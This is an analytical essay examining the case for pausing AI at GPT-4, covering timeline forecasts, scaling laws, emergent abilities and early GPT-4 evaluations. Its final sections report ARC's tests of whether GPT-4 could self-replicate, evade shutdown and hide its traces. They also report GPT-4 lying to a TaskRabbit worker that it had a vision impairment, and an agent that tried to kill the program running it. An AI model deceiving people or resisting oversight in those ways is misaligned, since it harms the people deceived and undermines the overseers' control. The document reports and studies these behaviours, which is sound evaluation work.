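The people who ran the campaign had shorter timelines. Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, interviewed FLI's president, Max Tegmark, for the news site Semafor six months after the letter. Tegmark said he saw a huge shift among the company leaders and leading researchers he talked to, from expecting AGI in decades to expecting it in two years, or one. He thought it "quite likely that we're very close", but said he did not know when it would happen. He also cited a prediction from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, that AGI would arrive in 2026 and superintelligence within a year of that.

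Only a few weeks later, AI Impacts' respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence for 2047. Part of the 21-year gap probably comes from definitions, since forecasters can use "AGI" to mean something well short of outperforming every human worker at every task. Part of it must also come from Tegmark's sources, who were leaders of AI companies. They had a commercial interest in sounding close to success, but they also saw their own unreleased models before anyone else did. Tegmark's account of their private views is second-hand and dates from September, so it can't establish what the drafters believed in March.

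Even with these short timelines, Tegmark did not say the next model would probably be dangerous. He compared the labs to drivers speeding towards a cliff covered in thick fog, where "nobody knows exactly where the edge is". This resembles Koppel's position, because a driver in fog has reason to brake well before the edge. But the comparison only works if there is a cliff and the road leads to it, which many of the surveyed researchers doubted.

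Tegmark also gave the clearest version of the argument that stopping would get harder. He said the easiest hardware to regulate was the GPU farms, clusters of specialised chips on which labs train their largest models. Few companies make the chips, and the sites use so much power that they can be detected from space. But he thought developers needed so many chips only because their software was "incredibly lousy", and that they would eventually get the same results with far fewer. When Albergotti asked whether smaller, more efficient models were encouraging, Tegmark said they made everything scarier and compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase.

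Together, these remarks imply that governments had a limited period in which they could find and stop a dangerous training run. Someone who held this view could want to halt at GPT-4 while thinking GPT-5 would be harmless. But Tegmark never applied the argument to the GPT-4 line, and he described the letter's purpose more simply, as giving policymakers time to catch up. The choice of GPT-4 is also hard to justify on these grounds, because the argument would support stopping at any model that still needed enough hardware to be noticed.

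### How the forecasts have fared

The date Tegmark took from Metaculus, 2026, has now come. AI has not yet met the strictest definitions of AGI, but the 2026 forecast looks much closer than the 2047 one. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is still a lower bar than AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical work such as wiring a house.

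Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Their forecast dates had been getting earlier all year. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large reduction came in November, after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given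 less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

One estimate for one company is a narrow basis for such a big change. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would undermine their main conclusions. The group has also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

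Most other forecasters had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did somewhat better, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, since most forecasters expected no large effects on output or jobs by now and none have appeared.

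Todd's scores are for predictions made mostly in 2025, so they don't directly test what people believed when the letter came out. Forecasts about mathematics provide a more direct test. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to one of the prize problems. Similar researchers gave 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, so there is good reason to distrust that date too.

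Progress can be faster than expected without the next model being dangerous. Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jumps. The belief that GPT-4's successor would probably be dangerous therefore now looks wrong, although it's hard to find anyone in the surveys or interviews who clearly held it. Koppel's view is harder to test, because with a 1% risk, a few harmless models are about what he would have expected.

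Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause too, followed by an international agreement, so they evidently believe that labs can still stop in late 2026. Their reason is much more specific than FLI's was. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would be extremely dangerous. They also warn that if a company trains such a system soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A pause that held at GPT-4 would have stopped the labs before that recipe existed.

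## Scaling and the unpredictability of the next model

FLI's case for a pause used the claims that more training compute reliably makes models more capable and that nobody can tell in advance which abilities a larger model will have. Both claims can be true because the first is about a model's average performance and the second is about particular tasks. Both came from published research, much of it by people at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had good support in March 2023. This research less clearly gave anyone a reason to stop at GPT-4 instead of an earlier or later model.

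### What a scaling law predicts

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Researchers measure its error by its loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a 50% chance, 2.3 if it gave it 10%, and zero if it gave it 100%.

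Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web text and measured their loss. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose, and one simple formula fitted runs whose compute differed by a factor of about a hundred million. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by roughly 11%, provided the developer chose a suitable model size and had enough data. Other design details mattered very little.

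For a model with a loss of 2.0, the 11% cut from ten times the compute would raise the probability it typically gives the right token from about 13.5% to about 17%. Such small improvements in average prediction can go with large changes in what a model is good for. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares the original GPT of 2018 with GPT-3, which had almost the same design but used about 20,000 times as much compute. The original GPT could sort short texts into categories but generally couldn't write coherent ones, while GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language work.

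For GPT-4, OpenAI used a scaling law of this form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The loss can't fall below c however much compute is used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI estimated a, b and c from small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used these estimates to predict the finished model's loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. According to Bowman, the small models together used about 0.1% of the resources that GPT-4 needed. OpenAI published the result as a graph on which GPT-4's compute counts as 1, so readers can see how accurate the prediction was without learning how much compute GPT-4 took.

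A scaling law is a curve fitted to past training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating it as a universal theorem, because the slope can differ between experimental settings. But by 2023 the trend had held long enough to give a lab planning a larger run good reason to expect a lower loss.

OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to an ability: GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the pass rate for each group from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded the predictions before GPT-4's training finished. They were close for every group except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

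This is the best evidence from the time against FLI's claim that larger models are unpredictable, but it covers a limited case. OpenAI's method forecasts how often a larger model will solve a problem, and it works only if every model in the series, including the small ones, can solve that problem at least once given enough attempts. It can't forecast performance on problems that the small models never solve.

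### The task that broke the trend

OpenAI admitted in the same report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gave the example of a task called hindsight neglect. The task comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

Suppose someone pays $100 for a 10% chance of winning $200, and wins. The bet was still a bad one, because it loses $80 on average. The hindsight neglect task tests whether a model can judge if such a bet was worth taking. The prompt first gives several solved examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet lost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these examples as correctly labelled but misleading, because a model could get all of them right from the outcome alone. The test question then pairs a bad bet with a win, or a good bet with a loss.

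OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they grew, probably because larger models are better at picking up patterns, including the wrong one. GPT-4 reversed the trend. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that it would do worse still.

The surprise was harmless, even welcome, but it showed that a lab could forecast a model's average error almost perfectly and still get the direction of change wrong on a particular task. OpenAI wrote that predicting future capabilities accurately was important for safety. It planned to register predictions of various capabilities before starting large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. OpenAI therefore agreed with FLI that labs could not yet reliably predict capabilities, but it treated this as a research problem to work on while building larger models.

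### Abilities that appear suddenly

The idea was more than a year old when FLI used it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., February 2022) described a "paradoxical combination" of predictable loss and unpredictable specific abilities. It was written by Anthropic staff, including Kaplan and several of his co-authors on the 2020 work. They compared the pattern to the weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than a given day. Any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can write, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes smoothly.

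The clearest example in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" is adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing, while the full model of 280 billion scored 60%. The paper says that harmful abilities might appear in the same way.

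Ganguli and colleagues also described how a language model can surprise its developer without being made larger. People can type anything into it, so the developer may not know about an ability until somebody happens to ask for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any subject.

They thought that predictable loss explained why labs kept building bigger models, because it made the investment safer. A company could estimate roughly how much better its next model would be on average and decide whether that was worth the cost, but it could not predict what new harms the model might bring. FLI made much the same point with more alarm when it complained about a race towards systems that nobody understands.

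The word "emergent" in the letter probably owes its popularity to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, whose authors came mostly from Google. By their definition, an emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On a graph, performance stays near the level of random guessing as compute grows, then rises sharply past some point. They collected examples from many model families, including these:

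| Ability | Model that first showed it | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Using written-out working to add eight-digit numbers, after fine-tuning | LaMDA (Google) | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Solving maths word problems better by reasoning step by step | LaMDA | 1 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
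| Answering questions designed to elicit common falsehoods | Gopher | 5 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 2.5 × 10^24 |

GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, the task in the last row. Its developers suggested that its basic design might be at fault and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM without that change but with about eight times GPT-3's compute. PaLM could do the task, so even GPT-3's developers had misjudged what would fix the failure.

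Wei and colleagues thought the compute needed for an ability could vary between models. They found that GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA model did little better than chance on 14 tasks, while a version of PaLM with fewer parameters and less training compute succeeded, perhaps because of better data. The thresholds in the table are therefore the points at which particular models first succeeded, and a later developer with better methods might reach the same ability with much less compute.

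Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, wrote for readers outside the field that a lab training a larger model than any before it is "buying a mystery box". The lab can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can predict little about what they will be or what precautions they will require. According to Bowman, a model often consistently fails at a task that a new model, trained the same way at five or ten times the scale, does well.

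He also reported that experienced forecasters had underestimated progress. In a competition that began in the summer of 2021, forecasters with access to experts and a cash incentive predicted the best scores that language models would get on two tests over the next four years. Within a year, models had substantially beaten the forecast for 2024. GPT-4 then beat the forecast for 2025 on the one test for which it had a score. Progress over time depends on how much labs spend as well as on what scaling does, so the forecasters' mistake doesn't show that the effect of compute is hard to predict.

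Bowman's survey came out on 2 April 2023, a few days after the letter became public, so the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could not have relied on it when drafting the letter. FLI did cite the survey ten days later in its policy brief, as its source on emergent capabilities. Bowman called the letter controversial but took no position on a pause. He wrote that people outside the research field should lead the decision about what to do.

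### The objection about scoring

The most important challenge to this research appeared on 28 April 2023, a month after the letter. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of the sudden jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement looks like a sudden jump.

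If an answer is 30 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is correct is p^30.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 0.1% |
| 0.95 | about 21% |
| 0.99 | about 74% |

The left-hand column rises gradually, but in the right-hand column an ability seems to appear suddenly. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 100 such questions, the first model would most likely score zero, and a researcher would conclude that it could not do the task at all.

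Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this on the GPT-3 family, using four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Ability seemed to jump when they marked answers right or wrong, but it improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on right-or-wrong marking.

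They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures: whether the model's answer exactly matched the correct one, or whether the model gave its highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a measure that accounts for how much probability the model gave to each option. Finally, they created false jumps in image-recognition systems, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough measure.

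Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this explanation a year earlier, when they warned that strict marking might hide gradual improvement. They had also found that on six emergent tasks, the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still close to random. Schaeffer and his co-authors turned the idea into a testable theory and showed that it explained much of the evidence.

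The Stanford HAI news article *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) presented the result as an answer to the pause letter's concern about emergent capabilities. It concluded that people need not worry about stumbling onto AGI. Schaeffer told the university that if AGI emerged, "we should be able to see it coming".

The paper itself was more careful. It said that nothing in it should be read as a claim that large language models can't have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported examples appeared to be mirages. The researchers also could not run their own tests on PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, because those models were private. Their experiments show that someone who already has the results from large models can often find a measure on which progress looks smooth. For Schaeffer's remark to hold, a forecaster would have to choose the right measure before the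 large model exists and know what level on it matters.

### Whole tasks

People who use a model usually need a fully correct answer. In his blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. Only 38 is useful, however close another answer is. He accepts that a smoother measure would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the strict score, but says he has seen no substantial evidence that one could.

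The same applies to someone trying to cause harm. A program that breaks into a computer has to work, and a recipe for a toxic chemical may produce nothing if one step is wrong. A model that gets 95% of the steps in a long procedure right is of little use to an attacker, but one that gets 99.9% right may be very useful. The change that matters to an attacker is therefore the jump in the right-hand column of the table.

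A smooth curve would still help a forecaster who knew how long the task was and how accurate each step had to be. If an answer is 30 tokens long, a model becomes useful somewhere between 95% and 99% accuracy per token. If it is 300 tokens long, a model with 99% accuracy per token gets the whole answer right only about 5% of the time, and it needs 99.9% to reach 74%. For real tasks, the required accuracy isn't given, and some steps matter much more than others. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jump height rises steadily with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Her coach can predict when she will succeed only by knowing the hurdle's height. Researchers may not know how to break a complex task into simple parts, especially if no model has done it yet. They could then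 forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

Schaeffer's argument is stronger when an attacker can check whether an answer works and keep asking, because the attacker then doesn't need a high success rate. A model that gives a completely correct answer 0.1% of the time has about a 63% chance of producing at least one in 1,000 attempts. The dangerous ability may therefore arrive gradually and earlier than a strict test suggests, and careful testing of smaller models could reveal it. The strict score is the better guide when a failed attempt is costly or gets the attacker caught.

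Some jumps also seem to remain when the measure changes. Wei pointed to the task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss itself bends sharply at a certain model size. He also cited hindsight neglect, where performance falls over several model sizes before rising sharply, and doubted that any scoring method would make that look predictable. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) quotes Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, who admired how Schaeffer and his co-authors had broken down multistep tasks but said "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected that Schaeffer's team had not explained how to predict which measures would show jumps, or when, so in her view the abilities remained unpredictable.

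### What later research found

Later experiments mostly support a middle position. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports how models scored on two large multiple-choice exams at intermediate points in their training. Accuracy and two smoother measures improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level. This could help with forecasting, because developers can predict loss. If an ability always appeared at a known loss, they could estimate the compute needed to produce it. But someone would first have to find that level by training a model past it.

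*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) raises a different difficulty. Researchers trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point. The results fell into separate clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure. Some runs learned a skill that others with the same size and data did not. If that also happens with very large models, which nobody can afford to train dozens of times, then even a perfect formula for compute would give only the odds of an ability appearing. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports several continuous measures changing abruptly together. Both papers used small models, so they show that real jumps can happen but provide little evidence of how common they are in a system like GPT-4.

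Some researchers question the word "emergent" for another reason. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the view that many apparently separate abilities come from one general skill, learning from the examples in a prompt. If so, large models acquire fewer new abilities than the long lists suggest. This could matter for explaining how models work, but it would do little to reassure a regulator worried about what the next model might do, because improvement in one general skill could open up many new uses at once.

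In November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concluded that the choice of measure explains some reported sudden changes in model behaviour but not others, and that it is still unclear which ones reflect real changes inside a model.

The more practical question for a pause is whether developers can now forecast abilities before training. They have made some progress, but mostly on ordinary tests and fairly small models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), published a year after the mirage paper and also led by Schaeffer, traces the difficulty on multiple-choice tests to the probability that a model puts on the wrong options. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) surveyed existing models and found that, more often than not, no predictable law linked average error to performance on a given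 task. Performance jumped on some tasks, showed no trend on others, and sometimes got worse before it improved. By contrast, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple curve under controlled conditions, although fine-tuning can shift a model's performance a lot at the same pre-training compute.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to forecast other models' scores on 66 tests. Its predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average. A standard formula was off by about 3.6 points, even though the researchers gave it the model's true future loss (the model's average error), which a real forecaster would have had to estimate. The neural network needs test scores from the first 20% of a training run, so it is of limited help in deciding whether to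 start one. The models the researchers used had at most 12 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GPT-3.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) offers a more promising approach to forecasting dangerous abilities. Small models all fail at hard reasoning problems, so their scores contain no trend to extend. Patel and colleagues give the model an expert's written solution and measure how well the model predicts each step. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the steps before them. The researchers combined several such measures to rank 18 models on hard tests, with an average correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36. The combined measures also roughly halved the error of existing methods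 when forecasting performance later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute.

A lab could in principle use this method to look for early signs of, say, skill at writing malicious code. But it would need expert solutions to the tasks it was worried about, so the method gives no warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. That was the kind of surprise Bowman meant by a mystery box.

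### Was the next model special?

Nothing in this research singles out the step after GPT-4. The abilities in the table of examples appeared in training runs ranging from about 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a spread of more than four orders of magnitude, and show no sign of clustering at a critical scale. Nobody outside the labs had seen a model larger than GPT-4, so nobody had evidence of a cluster just above it. The loss curves are smooth, so they don't suggest a natural stopping place either.

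Each new model was probably about as unpredictable as the last, but the harm a surprise could do was growing. A surprising new skill in a model that can barely add is harmless. GPT-4 could pass professional exams, write working code and hold a convincing conversation, so one more skill in its successor might have been dangerous in combination with these. This is a good reason to be more careful with each generation, but it doesn't show whether the right place to stop was GPT-4, the model after it or one several generations later.

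The strongest argument from this research for drawing the line at GPT-4 is that it was the largest model anyone could test. Researchers could only guess what a larger one would do. That gives some reason to stop at the newest model at any time, but in March 2023 people had barely begun to test GPT-4. GPT-3's developers learned only after training it that it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, and according to Bowman, researchers did not discover that it could reason step by step until several months after its wide public release. Six months without a larger model would have given people time to make similar discoveries about GPT-4.

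A pause would have helped less with predicting GPT-4's successor. After more than three years of further work, researchers can better forecast performance on known tasks, mostly for models much smaller than GPT-4, but they still can't reliably list a larger model's abilities before training it. If FLI had required a solution to that problem before ending the pause, the pause would still be in force.

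## What early tests of GPT-4 found

GPT-4 was the largest model that anyone outside a lab could examine, so the case for stopping there depended partly on what tests of it had found. OpenAI published the model's exam results in a technical report at release and its safety test results in a companion document, the *GPT-4 System Card*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, released its own study on 22 March, the date on FLI's letter. Everyone who ran these tests either worked for one of the two companies or had access on OpenAI's terms.

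### Exams written for people

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with people by giving it exams written for them, from the bar exam to a sommelier's theory paper. It did no training aimed at the exams, though a minority of the questions had turned up in the training data anyway. OpenAI scored each exam both with and without those questions and reported the lower result. These are some of the percentiles it gave, which compare each model with human test takers:

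| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 90th | about 10th |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | about 88th | about 40th |
| Graduate admission test (GRE), verbal | about 99th | about 63rd |
| GRE, quantitative | about 80th | about 25th |
| GRE, writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 99th–100th | 31st–33rd |
| AP Calculus BC (school exam) | 43rd–59th | 0–7th |
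| AP English Literature (school exam) | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on exams that test knowledge and short chains of reasoning, but no higher on GRE writing or English literature. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It was still poor at competitive programming. On Leetcode, a site of practice programming problems, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones, while GPT-3.5 solved 12 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones.

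OpenAI also had human raters compare the two models' answers to 5,214 prompts that people had typed into its products, without telling the raters which model had written which answer. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70% of the prompts, a clear improvement, but thought the older model did at least as well on the rest.

The bar exam result got the most publicity and had the weakest support. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of the 90th percentile figure. OpenAI cited sources for its other percentiles, but none covered the bar exam, whose organisers don't publish percentiles. The closest he found to an explanation was a footnote in an early draft of a paper by the researchers who had run the exam for OpenAI. The footnote mentioned a chart from "a recent exam administration".

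A chart from the February 2019 sitting in Illinois fits, since it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile and GPT-4 scored 298. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez worked out what the same score would mean against other groups:

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
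|---|---|---|
| Everyone who sat the exam in July | 68th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 15th |

Martínez gives both 45th and 48th for the last group. When he repeated the multiple-choice part of the exam, he got the same score as OpenAI, but he thought the essay grading had several flaws, so the 298 may be too high. The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

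Martínez's correction weakens the comparison with lawyers more than the comparison between models. Anyone who signed the letter believing that GPT-4 outperformed nine in ten lawyers had been misled. But GPT-4 did pass the bar exam after GPT-3.5 had failed it badly, which was a sounder reason to sign, and Martínez himself called the improvement an impressive leap.

A person who passes the bar exam can usually do much of the other work a lawyer does. That doesn't follow for a program trained on an enormous collection of text, which, as Martínez points out, in effect takes the exam with its books open. In MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, Natalie Shapira, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, says current evaluation methods create "the illusion that they have greater capabilities than what truly exists". FLI cited the exam results as evidence that AI systems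 were becoming human-competitive at general tasks, but the results support that claim only weakly for tasks other than exams.

### Microsoft's "sparks"

FLI's other source for the claim was a study titled "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research had used an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Because the training data might include the answers to standard benchmarks, they made up unusual tasks and published a selection of the conversations. They admitted that this approach was subjective and informal.

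In one test, GPT-4 proved that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line of the proof rhyming. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable way, it proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. It also drew a crude but recognisable unicorn by writing code in a language for technical diagrams. Bubeck's team concluded that people could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI.

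The team also described GPT-4's failures, which matter more for the question of control. GPT-4 writes one word after another and can't go back, so it did badly when the start of an answer depended on the end. Asked for a short poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, it opened with a line that made no sense backwards. It often got short sums wrong when it had to answer at once, and did far better when it could write out the steps. Writing out steps helps less with the poem, because the model has to plan the ending before it begins. The team had adopted a definition of intelligence that included planning, so by the team's own account GPT-4 fell short of that definition.

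Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models who backed the pause, emphasized GPT-4's limits in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall*. He wrote that planning on complex tasks remained unsolved, as Bubeck's team acknowledged, and that the model was still unreliable and still made things up. His larger complaint was that OpenAI and Microsoft had both published long papers about the model while revealing nothing about its design or training data, which he called "substituting press releases for science".

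Outsiders couldn't repeat the Microsoft tests either, because OpenAI fine-tuned the model further before launch and never released the version Bubeck's team had used. Hand-picked successes also show only that a model can do something at least once. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model or fear it needs to know how often it succeeds.

The study helps FLI's case by supporting the claim that GPT-4 was unusually general, but it also found that GPT-4 was weak at planning, which is the reason Stuart Russell gave for not expecting it to go rogue. The study probably had little effect on where FLI drew the line, since Microsoft released it on the date FLI put on the letter. FLI could have added the citation during the following week, while it was still gathering signatures, or the drafters may have seen an early copy.

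### Could GPT-4 survive on its own?

Only one of the early tests was about loss of control. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could, without human help, gather resources, copy itself to new computers and avoid being shut down. A model that could do this would be hard to stop, because switching off one copy would leave the others running.

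A language model only produces text, so ARC wrote a program that carried out the commands GPT-4 wrote. With it, GPT-4 could run code, write out its reasoning and hand parts of a job to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and a paid account for a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. ARC also tried smaller tasks, including tricking a particular person into giving up a password, installing an open-source model on a new server, and hiding the program's traces on its server.

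OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at these tasks in the wild, and elsewhere in the system card it wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of them. It also disclosed that ARC had tested several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which could take in more text at once and in some cases was better at solving problems. ARC also could not fine-tune the model for the tasks. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge it reliably, so no reliable judgment of that version existed when it went on sale.

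ARC tried to make up for the lack of fine-tuning by having people help the model, as Beth Barnes, who led the team, explained in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with Asterisk magazine. Sometimes the model wrote several possible next steps and a person picked the best, and sometimes a person corrected a made-up fact so that the model could carry on. ARC wanted to see whether the model would succeed once someone had fixed the mistakes that fine-tuning could probably remove. GPT-4 failed even with this help, which a model that had escaped human control would not have had, so the negative result is stronger than it first looks.

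Barnes was impressed by how quickly GPT-4 grasped the complicated set-up of servers and programs it was part of. But it was much worse at using what it knew. It could list the steps of a phishing campaign, in which a fake email leads the victim to a fake website, but it set about sending the email before building the website.

Barnes and her team ran a more systematic version of the trial later in 2023, after the letter, and reported it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). They gave 12 tasks to four agents, each a language model with software that let it act. They thought a system able to survive on its own would almost certainly manage most or all of them. People no longer helped agents that got stuck, and stepped in mainly to keep the tests safe and to override refusals.

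| Agent | Tasks completed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 | 1 |
| GPT-4 as released, with nearly the same software | 4 |
| GPT-4 as released, with simpler software | 2 |
| Claude, from Anthropic | 2 |

All four agents found a password stored on their own computer. The other successes were making a phone call through an online service, listing the day's most-read BBC articles, and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. No agent managed to set up a working Bitcoin wallet.

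In the phishing task, the target was a real student who had consented, but the released GPT-4 researched a different person with the same name. It then built an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page and got stuck in a loop while trying to sign up for web hosting. Another agent tried to test a script by shutting down the program that kept the agent running. Only the artificial set-up of the test prevented it from ending its own run.

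The first two rows of the table matter most for the GPT-4 line. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, not to improve its survival skills, but it still completed three more tasks than the early version. ARC's original trial had therefore tested a weaker model than the one millions of people were using by the time the letter came out. Kinniment and colleagues judged that even the stronger model was far from surviving on its own.

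### The TaskRabbit worker

A short excerpt in the system card became the best-known result of ARC's trial. In it, GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. CAPTCHAs are puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asks whether GPT-4 is a robot, and it replies that it has a vision impairment. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a later account with a log of the run, includes many details that OpenAI left out.

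ARC's researchers had chosen the plan. In the opening prompt, they told the model that it could not solve CAPTCHAs because it could not process images, and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves them. They gave the model a TaskRabbit login, an email address, a debit card with $250 on it and the false name Mary Brown. ARC had no browsing software yet, so a researcher typed and clicked as the model directed and described the screen to it in text.

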